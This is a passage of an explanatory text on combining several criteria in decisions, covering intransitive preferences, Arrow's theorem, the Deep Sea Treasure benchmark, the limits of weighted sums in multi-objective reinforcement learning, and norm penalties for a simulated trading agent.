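The mathematician Kenneth May suspected that people choose by counting the criteria on which each option is better. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth.

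Seventeen of the 62 students chose in this cycle. The group's majority choices formed the same cycle, with 39 to 23 for X over Y, 57 to 5 for Y over Z and 33 to 29 for Z over X. May concluded that utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately, because the theory requires transitive preferences and people with many criteria will often violate transitivity.

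The experiment does not establish this conclusion. Each student chose only once from each pair, so we cannot tell a settled preference from a passing one. Suppose a student is sure she prefers Y to Z but has no firm view about X, and answers both questions about X at random. She will produce May's cycle one time in four, and never the opposite one. If all 57 students who chose Y over Z had been like her, we would expect about 14 cycles, all in the direction May predicted. That assumption is extreme, but the example illustrates why neither the number of cycles nor their common direction shows that anyone was counting criteria.

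Repeating the questions helps distinguish between the explanations. According to *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018), Humphrey found that cyclic preferences persist when people face the same three options a second time. Two trials are still few, though, and Tversky listed May's experiment among the earlier ones that had failed to establish a significant violation of transitivity.

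### Ignoring small differences

Tversky had a different rule in mind, which he called a lexicographic semiorder. In an ordinary lexicographic order, the first criterion decides and later ones only break ties. In a semiorder, a small difference on the first criterion also counts as a tie. His example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that intelligence tests are not perfectly reliable. She chooses the applicant with the higher IQ if the difference is more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose that she has these applicants:

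X = (IQ 120, 6 years), Y = (IQ 123, 4 years), Z = (IQ 126, 2 years).

X and Y differ by 3 points, so she chooses X over Y for his experience. Y and Z also differ by 3 points, so she chooses Y over Z. But X and Z differ by 6 points, so she chooses Z over X, and her preferences form a cycle.

This cycle needs only two criteria. Like the program that swapped careers, the employer treats "too close to call" as "equal". She could avoid the cycle by giving every applicant a fixed place, sorting them into bands such as 120 to 124 and 125 to 129 and comparing experience only within a band. But an applicant with an IQ of 125 would then beat one with 124 regardless of experience, which the threshold was meant to prevent.

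To test whether people choose this way, Tversky devised five gambles. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so gamble e offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each card showed the prize in figures but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He expected people to choose between neighbours by the prize and between a and e by the chance.

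Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times between the two gambles in every pair, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. One student chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but chose a over e only 3 times. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. The violations were significant for five students by Tversky's statistical test.

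The effect depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 other students who took a shorter test, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, 6 when he widened the gaps between the chances, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes.

In a second experiment, Tversky asked another 36 undergraduates to choose between college applicants, described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told them that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to recommending a semiorder. Fifteen students passed the screening, and Tversky spaced new profiles to fit the threshold each seemed to be using. About 31 per cent of the triples in their choices were cyclic, compared with the 20 per cent expected if their underlying preferences were transitive. None of the students had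 noticed the cycles. One, when shown his choices, supposed that he had made a mistake, but after hearing the rule explained, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

Semiorders throw away information, since the employer never looks at experience when the IQ gap is large. Tversky also proved that cycles can arise when nothing is thrown away. Suppose that someone takes the difference between two options on each criterion, applies a function φ to it, and adds up the results:

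X is preferred to Y when φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) + φ₃(x₃ − y₃) > 0

Each φ is continuous and increasing, and a disadvantage counts as much against an option as an equal advantage counts for it. With three or more criteria, the preferences are always transitive only if every φ is linear (it multiplies the difference by a constant), which makes the rule a weighted sum.

Return to the rankings at the start of the section and give 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third:

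A = (2, 0, 1), B = (1, 2, 0), C = (0, 1, 2).

Each candidate's scores add up to 3. A's differences from B are 1, −2 and 1. If φ takes the square root of the size of each difference and keeps its sign, large differences count for less than their full size, and the total is 1 − 1.41 + 1 = 0.59. A therefore beats B, and by the same calculation B beats C and C beats A. If φ squares each difference and keeps its sign, large differences count for more than their full size. The total is then 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, so B beats A and the cycle reverses. Counting criteria is the extreme case in which every difference counts as 1, whatever its size.

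Tversky considered transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, but he doubted that people who violated it in his experiments were irrational. Comparing options one criterion at a time saves effort and usually gives a good approximation, and he had designed his gambles to exploit the method's weakness. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) goes further, using non-linear functions of differences to argue that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. The money pump is an objection to this view wherever somebody can profit from the approximation, as Tversky did in his laboratory.

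### Cycles or changes of mind

Tversky's students did not always choose the same way, and his conclusion depends on how one treats the variation. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to his statistical analysis, which did not allow participants to have different true preference orders. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object more broadly that a person whose preferences are transitive at every moment can still violate weak stochastic transitivity.

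In one example, an academic adviser meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever of two places is nearer to where she has just taught. She ranks the places A-B-C on Mondays, B-C-A on Wednesdays and C-A-B on Fridays. Over the weeks she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. These are the same rankings as for the three job applicants, with days of the week in place of criteria. The majorities among one person's choices can therefore form a cycle even though they never have a cyclic preference.

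Regenwetter and colleagues propose a test that allows for this. Any transitive ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. So if all of someone's choices come from transitive rankings, however often these change, then

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

where P is the proportion of times that the person makes the choice. The adviser is exactly at the limit. Another adviser, who chooses A over B and B over C nine times in ten but C over A three times in ten, is over it at 2.1, even though his majorities are perfectly transitive.

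Most of Tversky's evidence disappears under this test. The student who chose a over e 3 times chose e over a 17 times, a over c 14 times and c over e 12 times. In total, 43 of these 60 choices were in the direction of the cycle. Transitive rankings would allow at most 40 on average, and luck could easily account for the other three. Six of the eight students exceeded some such limit, but only one did so significantly, and Tversky had picked the eight from 18 for their apparent tendency to choose in cycles. Iverson and Falmagne had already found in 1985 that, with the correct statistical distribution, only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. A Bayesian analysis by Myung and colleagues in 2005 again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but, as Regenwetter and colleagues object, it did not include changing transitive rankings among the explanations it compared.

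Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set of cash gambles with equal average winnings, and a third set with prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Each student chose 20 times from every pair. Two of the 54 sets of choices, both from the same student, violated the limits significantly, which is no more than one would expect by chance.

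These results are strong evidence against the idea that many people follow a semiorder consistently. Someone who always chose a over c, c over e and e over a would score 3 on the test, far above the limit of 2. The results are weaker evidence against occasional cycles, because a person who follows a semiorder on some days and a transitive ranking on others may stay under the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues grant that a mixture including cyclic preferences might fit the same data. In simulations, their test detected 76.6 per cent of violations, but they drew those violations evenly from all the possibilities outside the limits, so we can infer little from this figure about how well the test detects violations close to the limits.

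Later work has mostly compared explicit models. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of the gambling task and fitted a simplified version of Tversky's rule of summed differences, which gives transitive or intransitive choices depending on its parameters. *Transitive Mate Preferences*, by Hongyi Wang, Zhilin He and Lisheng He, returned to May's subject and had people choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. All four of its transitive models explained the choices better than the four that allowed cycles. Stable cycles therefore seem to be uncommon in people, even where experimenters look for them, whereas a program that counts criteria will repeat the cycle every time.

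### Arrow's theorem

Other rules for combining rankings might be expected to do better than counting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that all of them have some serious fault. His theorem is about voters, but it applies equally to criteria. Suppose that there are at least three options, and that a method takes their rankings on a finite number of criteria and produces an overall ranking that is complete and transitive. No such method can satisfy all of these conditions:

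1. *Any rankings.* The method works however the criteria rank the options.
2. *Unanimity.* If every criterion ranks X above Y, so does the method.
3. *Independence.* The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each criterion orders X and Y.
4. *No dictator.* There is no single criterion whose strict rankings the method always follows, whatever the other criteria say.

Independence means that, when the method compares applicants A and B, it may use only the fact that A is ahead on the test and the interview and B is ahead on experience. If the applicant ahead on two criteria always wins, the result is a cycle. Arrow proved that no subtler rule for settling pairs can avoid both cycles and a dictator while respecting unanimity. For example, the weights in the within-pair sum left the cycle in place until one of them passed a half, and that criterion then became the dictator.

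| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Counting criteria won, or rescaling within each pair | A transitive overall ranking |
| Points for rank, or rescaling over the current options | Independence |
| Lexicographic order | No dictator |
| Dominance alone | A complete overall ranking |

Points for rank, the 2, 1 and 0 used above, put A, B and C level. But if C withdraws and each criterion gives 1 point to the better of the remaining two, A beats B by 2 points to 1. Dominance ranks one candidate above another only if no criterion puts the other ahead, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The first condition is the easiest to relax in particular cases. If a firm knew that its criteria would never produce one of the 12 cyclic combinations, it could safely compare candidates by counting criteria, but it would need some reason for thinking so.

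Using scores instead of rankings does not solve the problem if each criterion keeps its own arbitrary zero and unit, as Amartya Sen showed in 1970. The firm could record experience in months instead of years, and that choice should not affect who gets the job. But when the firm compares only two applicants, a change of unit can make the gap between them on one criterion arbitrarily large or small relative to the gaps on the others. A result that does not depend on the units can therefore use only the direction of each gap, which a ranking already provides.

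The theorem does not rule out scores on a common scale, because they also show how large a gap on one criterion is relative to a gap on another. With fixed end points, the firm's totals are complete and transitive, respect unanimity and have no dictator. They also satisfy a version of independence, since the order of two applicants depends only on their own scores. They violate Arrow's version, which requires a method to use only rankings. On the test scale that starts at 40, B beat C by about 1.77 to 1.67. If C's mark rises from 50 to 60, the applicants' rankings on every criterion stay the same, but C's total rises to about 1.83 and C gets the job. The firm can defend that change only if it can defend treating 60 marks as equal to 20 years of experience.

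## A treasure search in which weighted sums miss every compromise

A firm with fixed scales and fixed weights has no preference cycles, and if it is unsure about the weights, it can try several and see who wins under each. But an undominated outcome can lose under every possible set of weights. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) presented three test problems to support this point in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. One of them, Deep Sea Treasure, has become a standard test problem.

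A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid, ten squares wide and eleven deep, and moves one square at a time. Each column has one treasure on the sea floor, and treasures farther from the start are worth more. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, set out the rules: each step takes one unit of time, the search ends at the first treasure, and every move has exactly the intended effect. Detours only waste time, so the outcomes worth considering are the shortest trips to the ten treasures. None of these dominates another, because a better treasure always takes more steps.

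Suppose that the designer charges a fixed price for each step and scores a trip by its treasure minus the total charge. These are the scores on the original map at two prices:

| Treasure | Steps | Score at 5 per step | Score at 7 per step | Treasure needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | −6 | |
| 2 | 3 | −13 | −19 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | −22 | −32 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | −30 | −44 | 42.0 |
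| 8 | 8 | −32 | −48 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | −29 | −47 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | −41 | −67 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 14 | −20 | −48 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | −11 | −45 | 110.3 |
| 124 | 19 | 29 | −9 | |

At a penalty of 5 per step the furthest treasure wins, and at 7 the nearest one does. If p is the penalty, the nearest scores 1 − p and the furthest 124 − 19p, so they tie when 18p = 123, or p ≈ 6.83. The last column gives the treasure each compromise would need to tie with both at that penalty, and all eight fall far short. Every compromise still loses to the nearest treasure if the penalty rises, because it takes more steps and so its score drops more, and to the furthest if the penalty falls, because it takes fewer steps and so gains less.

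Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, trained a submarine with ten evenly spaced pairs of weights. After about 200 rounds of training, it fetched only the treasure of 1 or the treasure of 124. The even spacing is also misleading, because with a weight of w on treasure and 1 − w on time, each step counts as much as (1 − w)/w units of treasure, and this exceeds 6.83 for only two of the ten pairs.

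Suppose someone wants a trip of moderate length and tunes the penalty per step by hand, lowering it gradually. Between 6.9 and 6.8, the submarine switches from one-step trips to nineteen-step trips. She might well conclude, wrongly, that the map has no treasures in between.

### The convex hull

A graph shows why, with each trip plotted as a point, treasure on one axis and time saved on the other. Trips with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The winner is the last point the line touches as it slides outwards. That point is always on the convex hull, the outline of an elastic band stretched around all the points. In Deep Sea Treasure, the band runs straight from the nearest treasure to the furthest, and the eight compromises lie inside it.

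The same holds with more criteria, where the line becomes a plane. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) states that the policies that are optimal under some weighted sum are those on the convex hull, which is a subset of the Pareto front. The hull can also be used to compute how large a penalty must be before an agent obeys a norm.

How much a weighted sum misses depends on the shape of the front, and the original Deep Sea Treasure map is an extreme case. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a redrawn map on which each treasure scores highest under roughly a tenth of the possible weights. The original map therefore shows that weighted sums can miss every compromise, but not that they usually do. Shah and Jeewa's *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared multi-objective reinforcement learning algorithms and found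 that scoring functions often have difficulty approximating the front accurately.

### Tossing a coin between policies

The submarine could also toss a coin before it sets out, going to the furthest treasure on heads and the nearest on tails. On average it then brings back 62.5 in 10 steps, which is more treasure in less time than the compromise of 50 in 14 steps. By changing the odds, the submarine can reach any average on the straight line between the two extremes, and every compromise has an average on that line which dominates it. The eight compromises are undominated only among policies that do not randomise.

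If the submarine dives every day and its owner cares only about the yearly totals, the weighted sum has therefore missed nothing she should want. But it still won't find the right odds for her, because at any weight other than 6.83 one of the extremes scores highest, and at exactly 6.83 all odds score the same.

Randomising doesn't help an owner who cares about the single trip. Suppose she needs at least 20 in treasure and has air for 15 steps. The trips to 24 and 50 both meet her needs, but a coin toss never does, because one result brings back too little and the other takes too long. Van Moffaert and Nowé make the same point about medicine, following work by Daniel Lizotte and colleagues on clinical data. If one treatment is effective but has severe side effects and another is mild but weak, assigning them at random may give a good average over many patients but be unacceptable for each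 one.

### Nonlinear scoring

A score can rank an outcome in a dent highest if its lines of equal value are curved. One such score multiplies the treasure by the number of steps left before a deadline of 20. The nearest treasure scores 1 × 19 = 19 and the furthest 124 × 1 = 124, but the treasure of 50 scores 50 × 6 = 300, the highest of the ten.

The Chebyshev score, a common choice in the research literature, measures how far each outcome falls short of an ideal one and counts only the largest weighted shortfall. The ideal here is a treasure of 124 reached in one step. If one step counts as much as 5 in treasure, the trip to 50 falls short by 74 in treasure and by 13 × 5 = 65 in time, so its score is 74. The trip to 74 scores 80, the trip to 124 scores 90 and the trip to the nearest treasure scores 123. Lower scores are better, so the treasure of 50 ranks first, whereas a weighted sum with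 the same rate of 5 ranks the furthest treasure first.

With a nonlinear score, one has to say whether to average before or after scoring. Cassimon and colleagues give the two possibilities, which in words are:

- the expected score of the total: score each trip, then average the scores;
- the score of the expected total: average the trips, then score the average.

A weighted sum gives the same answer whether we average the trips' scores or score the average trip, but the product score does not. Under the coin toss, the submarine scores 19 or 124 with equal probability, so its expected score is 71.5. Its average trip is 62.5 in 10 steps, which scores 62.5 × 10 = 625. The treasure of 50 scores 300 for certain, so it beats the coin toss if we average the scores but loses if we score the average trip.

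According to Cassimon and colleagues, the first calculation suits a user who benefits from a single run, such as someone designing a neural network, who needs only one good result. The second suits a user who benefits from the average of many runs, such as someone controlling traffic lights. The second calculation conflicts with expected utility theory. It gives the coin toss a score of 625 although its two prizes score 19 and 124, and nobody who maximises an expected score can prefer a lottery to every one of its prizes. In effect, the calculation violates independence, as the animal with a limit on its safety balance did.

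Nonlinear scores also make learning harder. Ordinary algorithms split a return into the reward for the next step and the value of everything after it. The product score cannot be split like this, because the value of a treasure depends on how many steps the submarine has already used. Van Moffaert and Nowé note that the Chebyshev score has the same problem, so algorithms using it are not guaranteed to find the best policy. In their experiment, the Chebyshev score did better than the weighted sum but still missed part of the front. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes an algorithm that reaches the dent by taking the rewards collected so far as an extra input, which again requires memory.

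### Keeping one value for each objective

The alternative is a vector-valued objective, where the agent receives one reward for treasure and another for time, and keeps a separate total of each. The algorithm then looks for all the undominated policies instead of a single best one.

Van Moffaert and Nowé's algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, adapts a standard method called Q-learning. For each square and each move, ordinary Q-learning stores one estimate of the best return that can follow. Pareto Q-learning stores a set of them, and updates it as follows:

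1. It records the average immediate reward for the move, here no treasure and −1 for time.
2. It collects the returns available from the next square and discards any that another return in the collection dominates.
3. It adds the immediate reward to each return that is left.

The algorithm learned more slowly than the weighted sums at first, but its sets at the starting square ended up containing all ten trips on the front. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) also recovers all ten with a different vector-based method, while one of the paper's comparison methods found only the two extremes.

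An agent trying to follow one of these policies can end up with a dominated trip if it picks any undominated move at each square. Suppose the submarine has moved six squares to the right and is above the treasure of 24. It can dive seven squares for that treasure, or go back one and dive four for the treasure of 16. Neither option dominates the other from there. But the second makes the whole trip eleven steps long, and the submarine could have reached the 16 in nine. Pareto Q-learning avoids this by fixing a target at the start and subtracting what it has already received. If the target is 50 in 14 steps, then after one step it looks for a move that leads to 50 in 13.

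The owner still has to choose one of the ten trips, either directly or by stating a rule. "The most treasure within 15 steps" selects the treasure worth 50, and "the quickest trip for at least 20" selects the one worth 24. If her air supply changes, she can apply the rule again to the same list without retraining the submarine. In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues accept that a user ultimately gets a single quantity of utility from a policy. They argue for vectors because it can be impossible, infeasible or undesirable to write that quantity down when the agent has to learn.

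### What one Markov reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when a single reward, not necessarily a weighted sum, can replace a whole list of rewards. They start with an agent that has several rewards and a rule that ranks all its policies by their expected returns on each. They then look for one Markov reward, with the same states, actions and discount, that ranks all the policies in the same order. They prove that such a reward exists only if some weighted sum of the original rewards gives that order.

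The rule "maximise whichever return is lowest" shows why. Suppose one policy has expected returns of 4 and 0, and another has 0 and 4. The lowest return is 0 for both, so the rule ranks them equally. Choosing between them by coin toss gives expected returns of 2 and 2, which the rule prefers. But any single reward that gives the two policies the same expected return must also give the coin toss that return.

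Skalse and Abate work out the exceptions for four rules. In each case a single reward is enough only when the conflict between the objectives has disappeared:

| Rule | When one Markov reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Maximise the first return and use the others only to break ties | All rewards that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly the reverse order |
| Maximise the lowest return | The same reward has the lowest return under every policy |
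| Reach as many thresholds as possible | For each threshold, either every policy reaches it or none does |
| Reach a threshold on the first return, then maximise the second | Both rewards rank policies identically, or the first return never exceeds the threshold, or it never falls below it |

The theorem is about ranking every policy, which is harder than making one policy come out on top. Skalse and Abate point out that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, there is a Markov reward that makes it the best. A designer who wants the treasure of 50 can reward that treasure alone and subtract a little for each step. Skalse and Abate reject this weaker test because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. The objection is fair, since a submarine rewarded only for the treasure of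 50 learns nothing about which of the other nine trips is second best. The weaker test also requires the designer to know the best policy before she starts.

The condition that the states stay the same also matters. If the submarine can also observe how many steps it has used, the designer can set the reward for reaching a treasure to the product score, and this single reward then expresses the expected score exactly. No addition to the states lets a single reward express the score of the expected total, because that score ranks the coin toss above both of its prizes.

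### Vamplew against Silver

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. This goes beyond Sutton's reward hypothesis, which was about goals. By reward they meant a scalar, which they wrote can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective learning as a special case and preferred to solve the general problem, because its solution would also solve the special cases.

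Vamplew and colleagues reply that Silver's group has mistaken the special case for the general one. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also works for scalars, but not the reverse. They add that weighted sums cannot reach the concave parts of a Pareto front, and that an agent that sees only the total has no basis for adapting when the importance of its parts changes. Pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they argue that no single signal could combine drives that work on such different timescales.

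Deep Sea Treasure shows that weighted sums can miss every compromise, but it doesn't show that scalar rewards are inadequate. Suppose the submarine's reward is the base-2 logarithm of its treasure's value, minus 0.3 points per step. The treasure of 50 earns about 5.64 points and loses 4.2 over 14 steps, which leaves 1.44. The treasure of 16 leaves 1.3, the one of 124 leaves 1.25, and the others leave less. This scalar reward therefore selects a compromise without a special rule for that treasure. The result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, because the new reward depends on the logarithm of the treasure, whose average cannot be calculated from the average treasure alone.

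Silver's group claimed too much about risk. Someone may prefer a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble returns 5.5 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot in general add this caution to an existing return, at least while the states stay the same. The reply about generality is also not decisive, because a vector does not select an action until someone adds a rule for choosing.

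The best argument from Vamplew's group is adaptability. The owner with a list of ten trips can respond at once to a new deadline. A defender of scalar reward could add the deadline to the submarine's observations and train the submarine on many deadlines, which would work as long as the designer had foreseen what might change. The group's biological argument is weaker, because a single score can weight pain heavily now and hunger heavily later, as circumstances change.

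### Sets of utility functions that must agree

Vectors of expected returns are one way to represent a partial order, and decision theory has a more general one. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out what remains of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without completeness. Suppose that preferences among lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence, and that they are continuous in the sense that a comparison which holds all along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at its limit. Then, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, there is a set U of utility functions such that

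X is at least as good as Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in U

where E stands for the expected value. The converse also holds. If U has one member, this is the original theorem. If it has several, they work like a committee that must be unanimous, and any disagreement leaves the pair incomparable. The practice of ranking two careers only when every exchange rate agrees has this form, and so does Wang's agent with several reward models.

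The committee can include members that combine criteria. Suppose the submarine's owner has one utility function that counts only treasure and another that counts only time. Both rank the coin toss above the trip to 50, because it averages 62.5 treasure rather than 50 and 10 steps rather than 14, so she prefers the coin toss even though her preferences are incomplete. Adding the product score as a third member makes the two options incomparable, because it scores the trip at 300 and the coin toss at an expected 71.5. An agent that keeps only the average of each criterion therefore assumes that a gamble can substitute for a compromise.

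### Learning from people who cannot choose

Engineers often learn a reward from people's choices instead of writing it themselves. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person sees two examples of behaviour and says which is better. The usual statistical model, called Bradley-Terry, gives each example a score and assumes that the larger the difference in scores, the more likely the person is to choose the higher-scoring one. When the person cannot choose, engineers commonly discard the comparison.

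Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep it. Their expert can give four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. The model gives each example one utility per objective and looks at the differences between the two. Each answer gets a number of points:

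- first better: half the sum of the differences;
- second better: minus half the sum;
- equivalent: a constant α;
- incomparable: a constant β, plus γ times a measure of how unevenly the differences are spread.

The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its points. With two objectives, the measure of spread is the gap between the two differences divided by √2. Taking α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.71, the model predicts:

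| Differences (first minus second) | First better | Second better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| 3 and −3 | 4% | 4% | 11% | 81% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |

With two objectives and β = 0, setting γ to 1/√2 (about 0.71) gives "incomparable" more points than either preference exactly when the differences have opposite signs. If γ is larger, the model predicts that some people will call a pair incomparable even though one option dominates, because it is much better on one objective and only slightly better on the other. If γ is smaller, a large gain on one objective can outweigh a small loss on the other, as in a weighted sum. Drago and colleagues require only that the most likely answer be correct when the differences are all zero or all extremely large, so their conditions allow all three kinds of expert.

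Engineers like to fit such models with a convex loss, a bowl-shaped measure of error, because any local minimum is then the lowest point overall. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with two or more objectives can meet their conditions and have a convex loss for every answer. The problem is the fourth answer, "incomparable". Roughly, it should be likely when the first option is far ahead on treasure and far behind on time, and also in the reverse case, but not halfway between them, where the options are equal. Its loss would have to be low at both extremes and higher in the middle, so it can't be convex. Their bound on the error therefore includes a part that need not vanish. They also assume that the engineer knows the number of objectives, since finding the smallest number that fits a given partial order is computationally intractable in general.

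### How many policies are left

A list of ten trips is easy to read, but most lists are much longer. *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision* (Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas, 2020) shows that the number of undominated results stays manageable if runs have a limited length, rewards are whole numbers within fixed bounds, actions have deterministic effects and there is no discounting. Deep Sea Treasure meets all four conditions. If any one fails, the number can grow exponentially.

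In one of their examples, an agent makes a series of choices, each adding a reward to one of two objectives, and the reward doubles with each choice. Every series of choices gives a different pair of totals, and since the two totals add up to the same amount every time, no pair dominates another. Ten choices give 1,024 undominated results, and thirty give more than a billion. If runs can go on indefinitely, even a world with two states can have infinitely many undominated results.

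Chance has a similar effect. Mandow and colleagues changed Deep Sea Treasure so that the submarine moves only right or down, and goes the wrong way 20 per cent of the time when both moves are possible. The first three columns of the map give 6 undominated results, four give 56, five give 3,542 and six give 34,243. In the original version, six columns give six undominated trips. The exact calculation for seven columns of the changed version did not finish in 96 hours.

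Most of these results differ very little, so rounding helps. When Mandow and colleagues rounded values to the nearest 0.1, the six columns gave 36 results and the full map gave 108. The approximation was close to the exact front where they could check it. Most people still wouldn't want to compare 108 policies one by one, so the submarine's owner will probably fall back on a rule such as "the most treasure in an average of 15 steps". This rule also ranks all the policies that meet the limit by a single number, but she can check the limit against her air supply, which she can't do with a weight per step.

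## A trading agent that must obey several norms

The submarine's air supply limits what it can do. A norm limits what an agent may do. It is an obligation, prohibition or permission, and an agent can violate it. Suppose that a designer builds an automated trader to carry goods to market, and that it must neither injure anyone nor litter. It has three policies to choose from:

- P injures someone once;
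- Q litters twelve times;
- R injures someone once and litters twelve times.

P dominates R because it does as well on one norm and better on the other, and Q dominates R for the same reason. P and Q are incomparable if nobody has ranked the two norms or agreed on how much litter is as bad as an injury.

The designer now sets a penalty of 10 for each injury and 1 for each piece of litter. P scores −10, Q scores −12 and R scores −22. R comes last, as it would with any positive penalties, but the injury ranks above the litter. Fixed scores like these cannot produce a preference cycle, but here they give a ranking the designer did not want.

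A larger penalty for injury doesn't solve the problem, because enough litter will outweigh any finite penalty. If the penalty is 1,000 for an injury and 1 for each piece of litter, then 1,001 pieces of litter outweigh an injury. The designer can give injuries strict priority by summing penalties only if she knows how much litter is possible. If the trader can drop at most twelve pieces, any injury penalty above 12 is enough.

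Discounting limits the total penalty for litter, but it also shrinks the penalty for later injuries. With a discount factor of 0.9, dropping one piece of litter at every step forever adds up to a penalty of 10, so an immediate injury with a penalty of 100 outweighs it. The same injury 22 steps ahead, however, has a discounted penalty of less than 10, so the trader would choose it over dropping ten pieces of litter now. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, discount violations in this way, but they admit that it is debatable whether a later wrong should count for less.

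The total also depends on how the rules are written. If Q litters only six times, it scores −6 and beats P. Now suppose the rulebook contains both "do not litter" and "leave public places clean", with a penalty of 1 for each. Every dropped wrapper breaks two norms, so Q scores −12 and P, which causes the injury, wins again. The overlap doesn't affect dominance, because a policy that does better on one of the two norms also does better on the other. A designer who sums penalties has to check for overlapping norms, which are common in human rulebooks.

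### From priorities to penalties

A designer may know which norm matters more but not what the penalties should be. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, let the designer rank the norms and have a program compute the penalties. They test this on the Travelling Merchant, a simulated trader on a grid with its home on one side and a market on the other. The merchant earns points for gathering wood and ore and for unloading them at the market, and loses points for unloading them anywhere else. Bandits attack it in some squares. It can then fight, hand over its goods or try to escape, but escape attempts always fail.

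In the main test, the merchant has two norms. The more important one is to reach the market before sunset, and the less important one is to avoid dangerous areas. The merchant cannot obey both because every route to the market passes through a dangerous area.

Each norm has a violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the merchant breaks the norm. The first norm's formula means "at some point the merchant is at home, and it does not reach the market before the sun goes down", and the second's means "at some point the merchant is in a dangerous area". The program turns each formula into a small automaton, which uses a few internal states to track the relevant events. The merchant observes these states as well as its surroundings, so the reward can be Markov even though violations depend on past events. For example, being away from the market at sunset breaks the first norm only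 if the merchant has set out from home. When an automaton registers a violation, the merchant receives the penalty and the automaton resets, so that later violations also count.

The program then works out the penalties in three steps:

1. It finds the policies that are best under some choice of positive penalties, with the weight on earnings fixed at 1. These lie on the convex hull, as the treasure search showed.
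2. From these it picks the policy that the priority order puts first, which is the one with the fewest expected violations of the top norm and, among policies that tie on that, the fewest of the next. The counts are discounted.
3. It looks for the smallest penalties that make this policy win:

minimise r₁ + r₂ + … so that score(chosen policy) ≥ score(other policy) + ε for every other policy on the hull

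Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the penalties, all greater than zero, and ε is a small positive margin. The score is the expected return after penalties.

A weighted sum can always select the policy that a strict priority order ranks first, even though it could not select the compromises in the treasure search. Because the grid has finitely many states and actions, the gap on the top norm between the best policies and the next best has a minimum size, and the gap on everything else has a maximum. A large enough penalty on the top norm makes the first gap outweigh the second, and the same holds for each later norm. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the merchant's penalties only have to rank the right policy first.

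The method worked. When the merchant had only the norm against danger, it circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms and the computed penalties, it went through the first dangerous area to reach the market before sunset, but avoided a second one even though the route through it offered more resources.

### Why the lesser norm has the larger penalty

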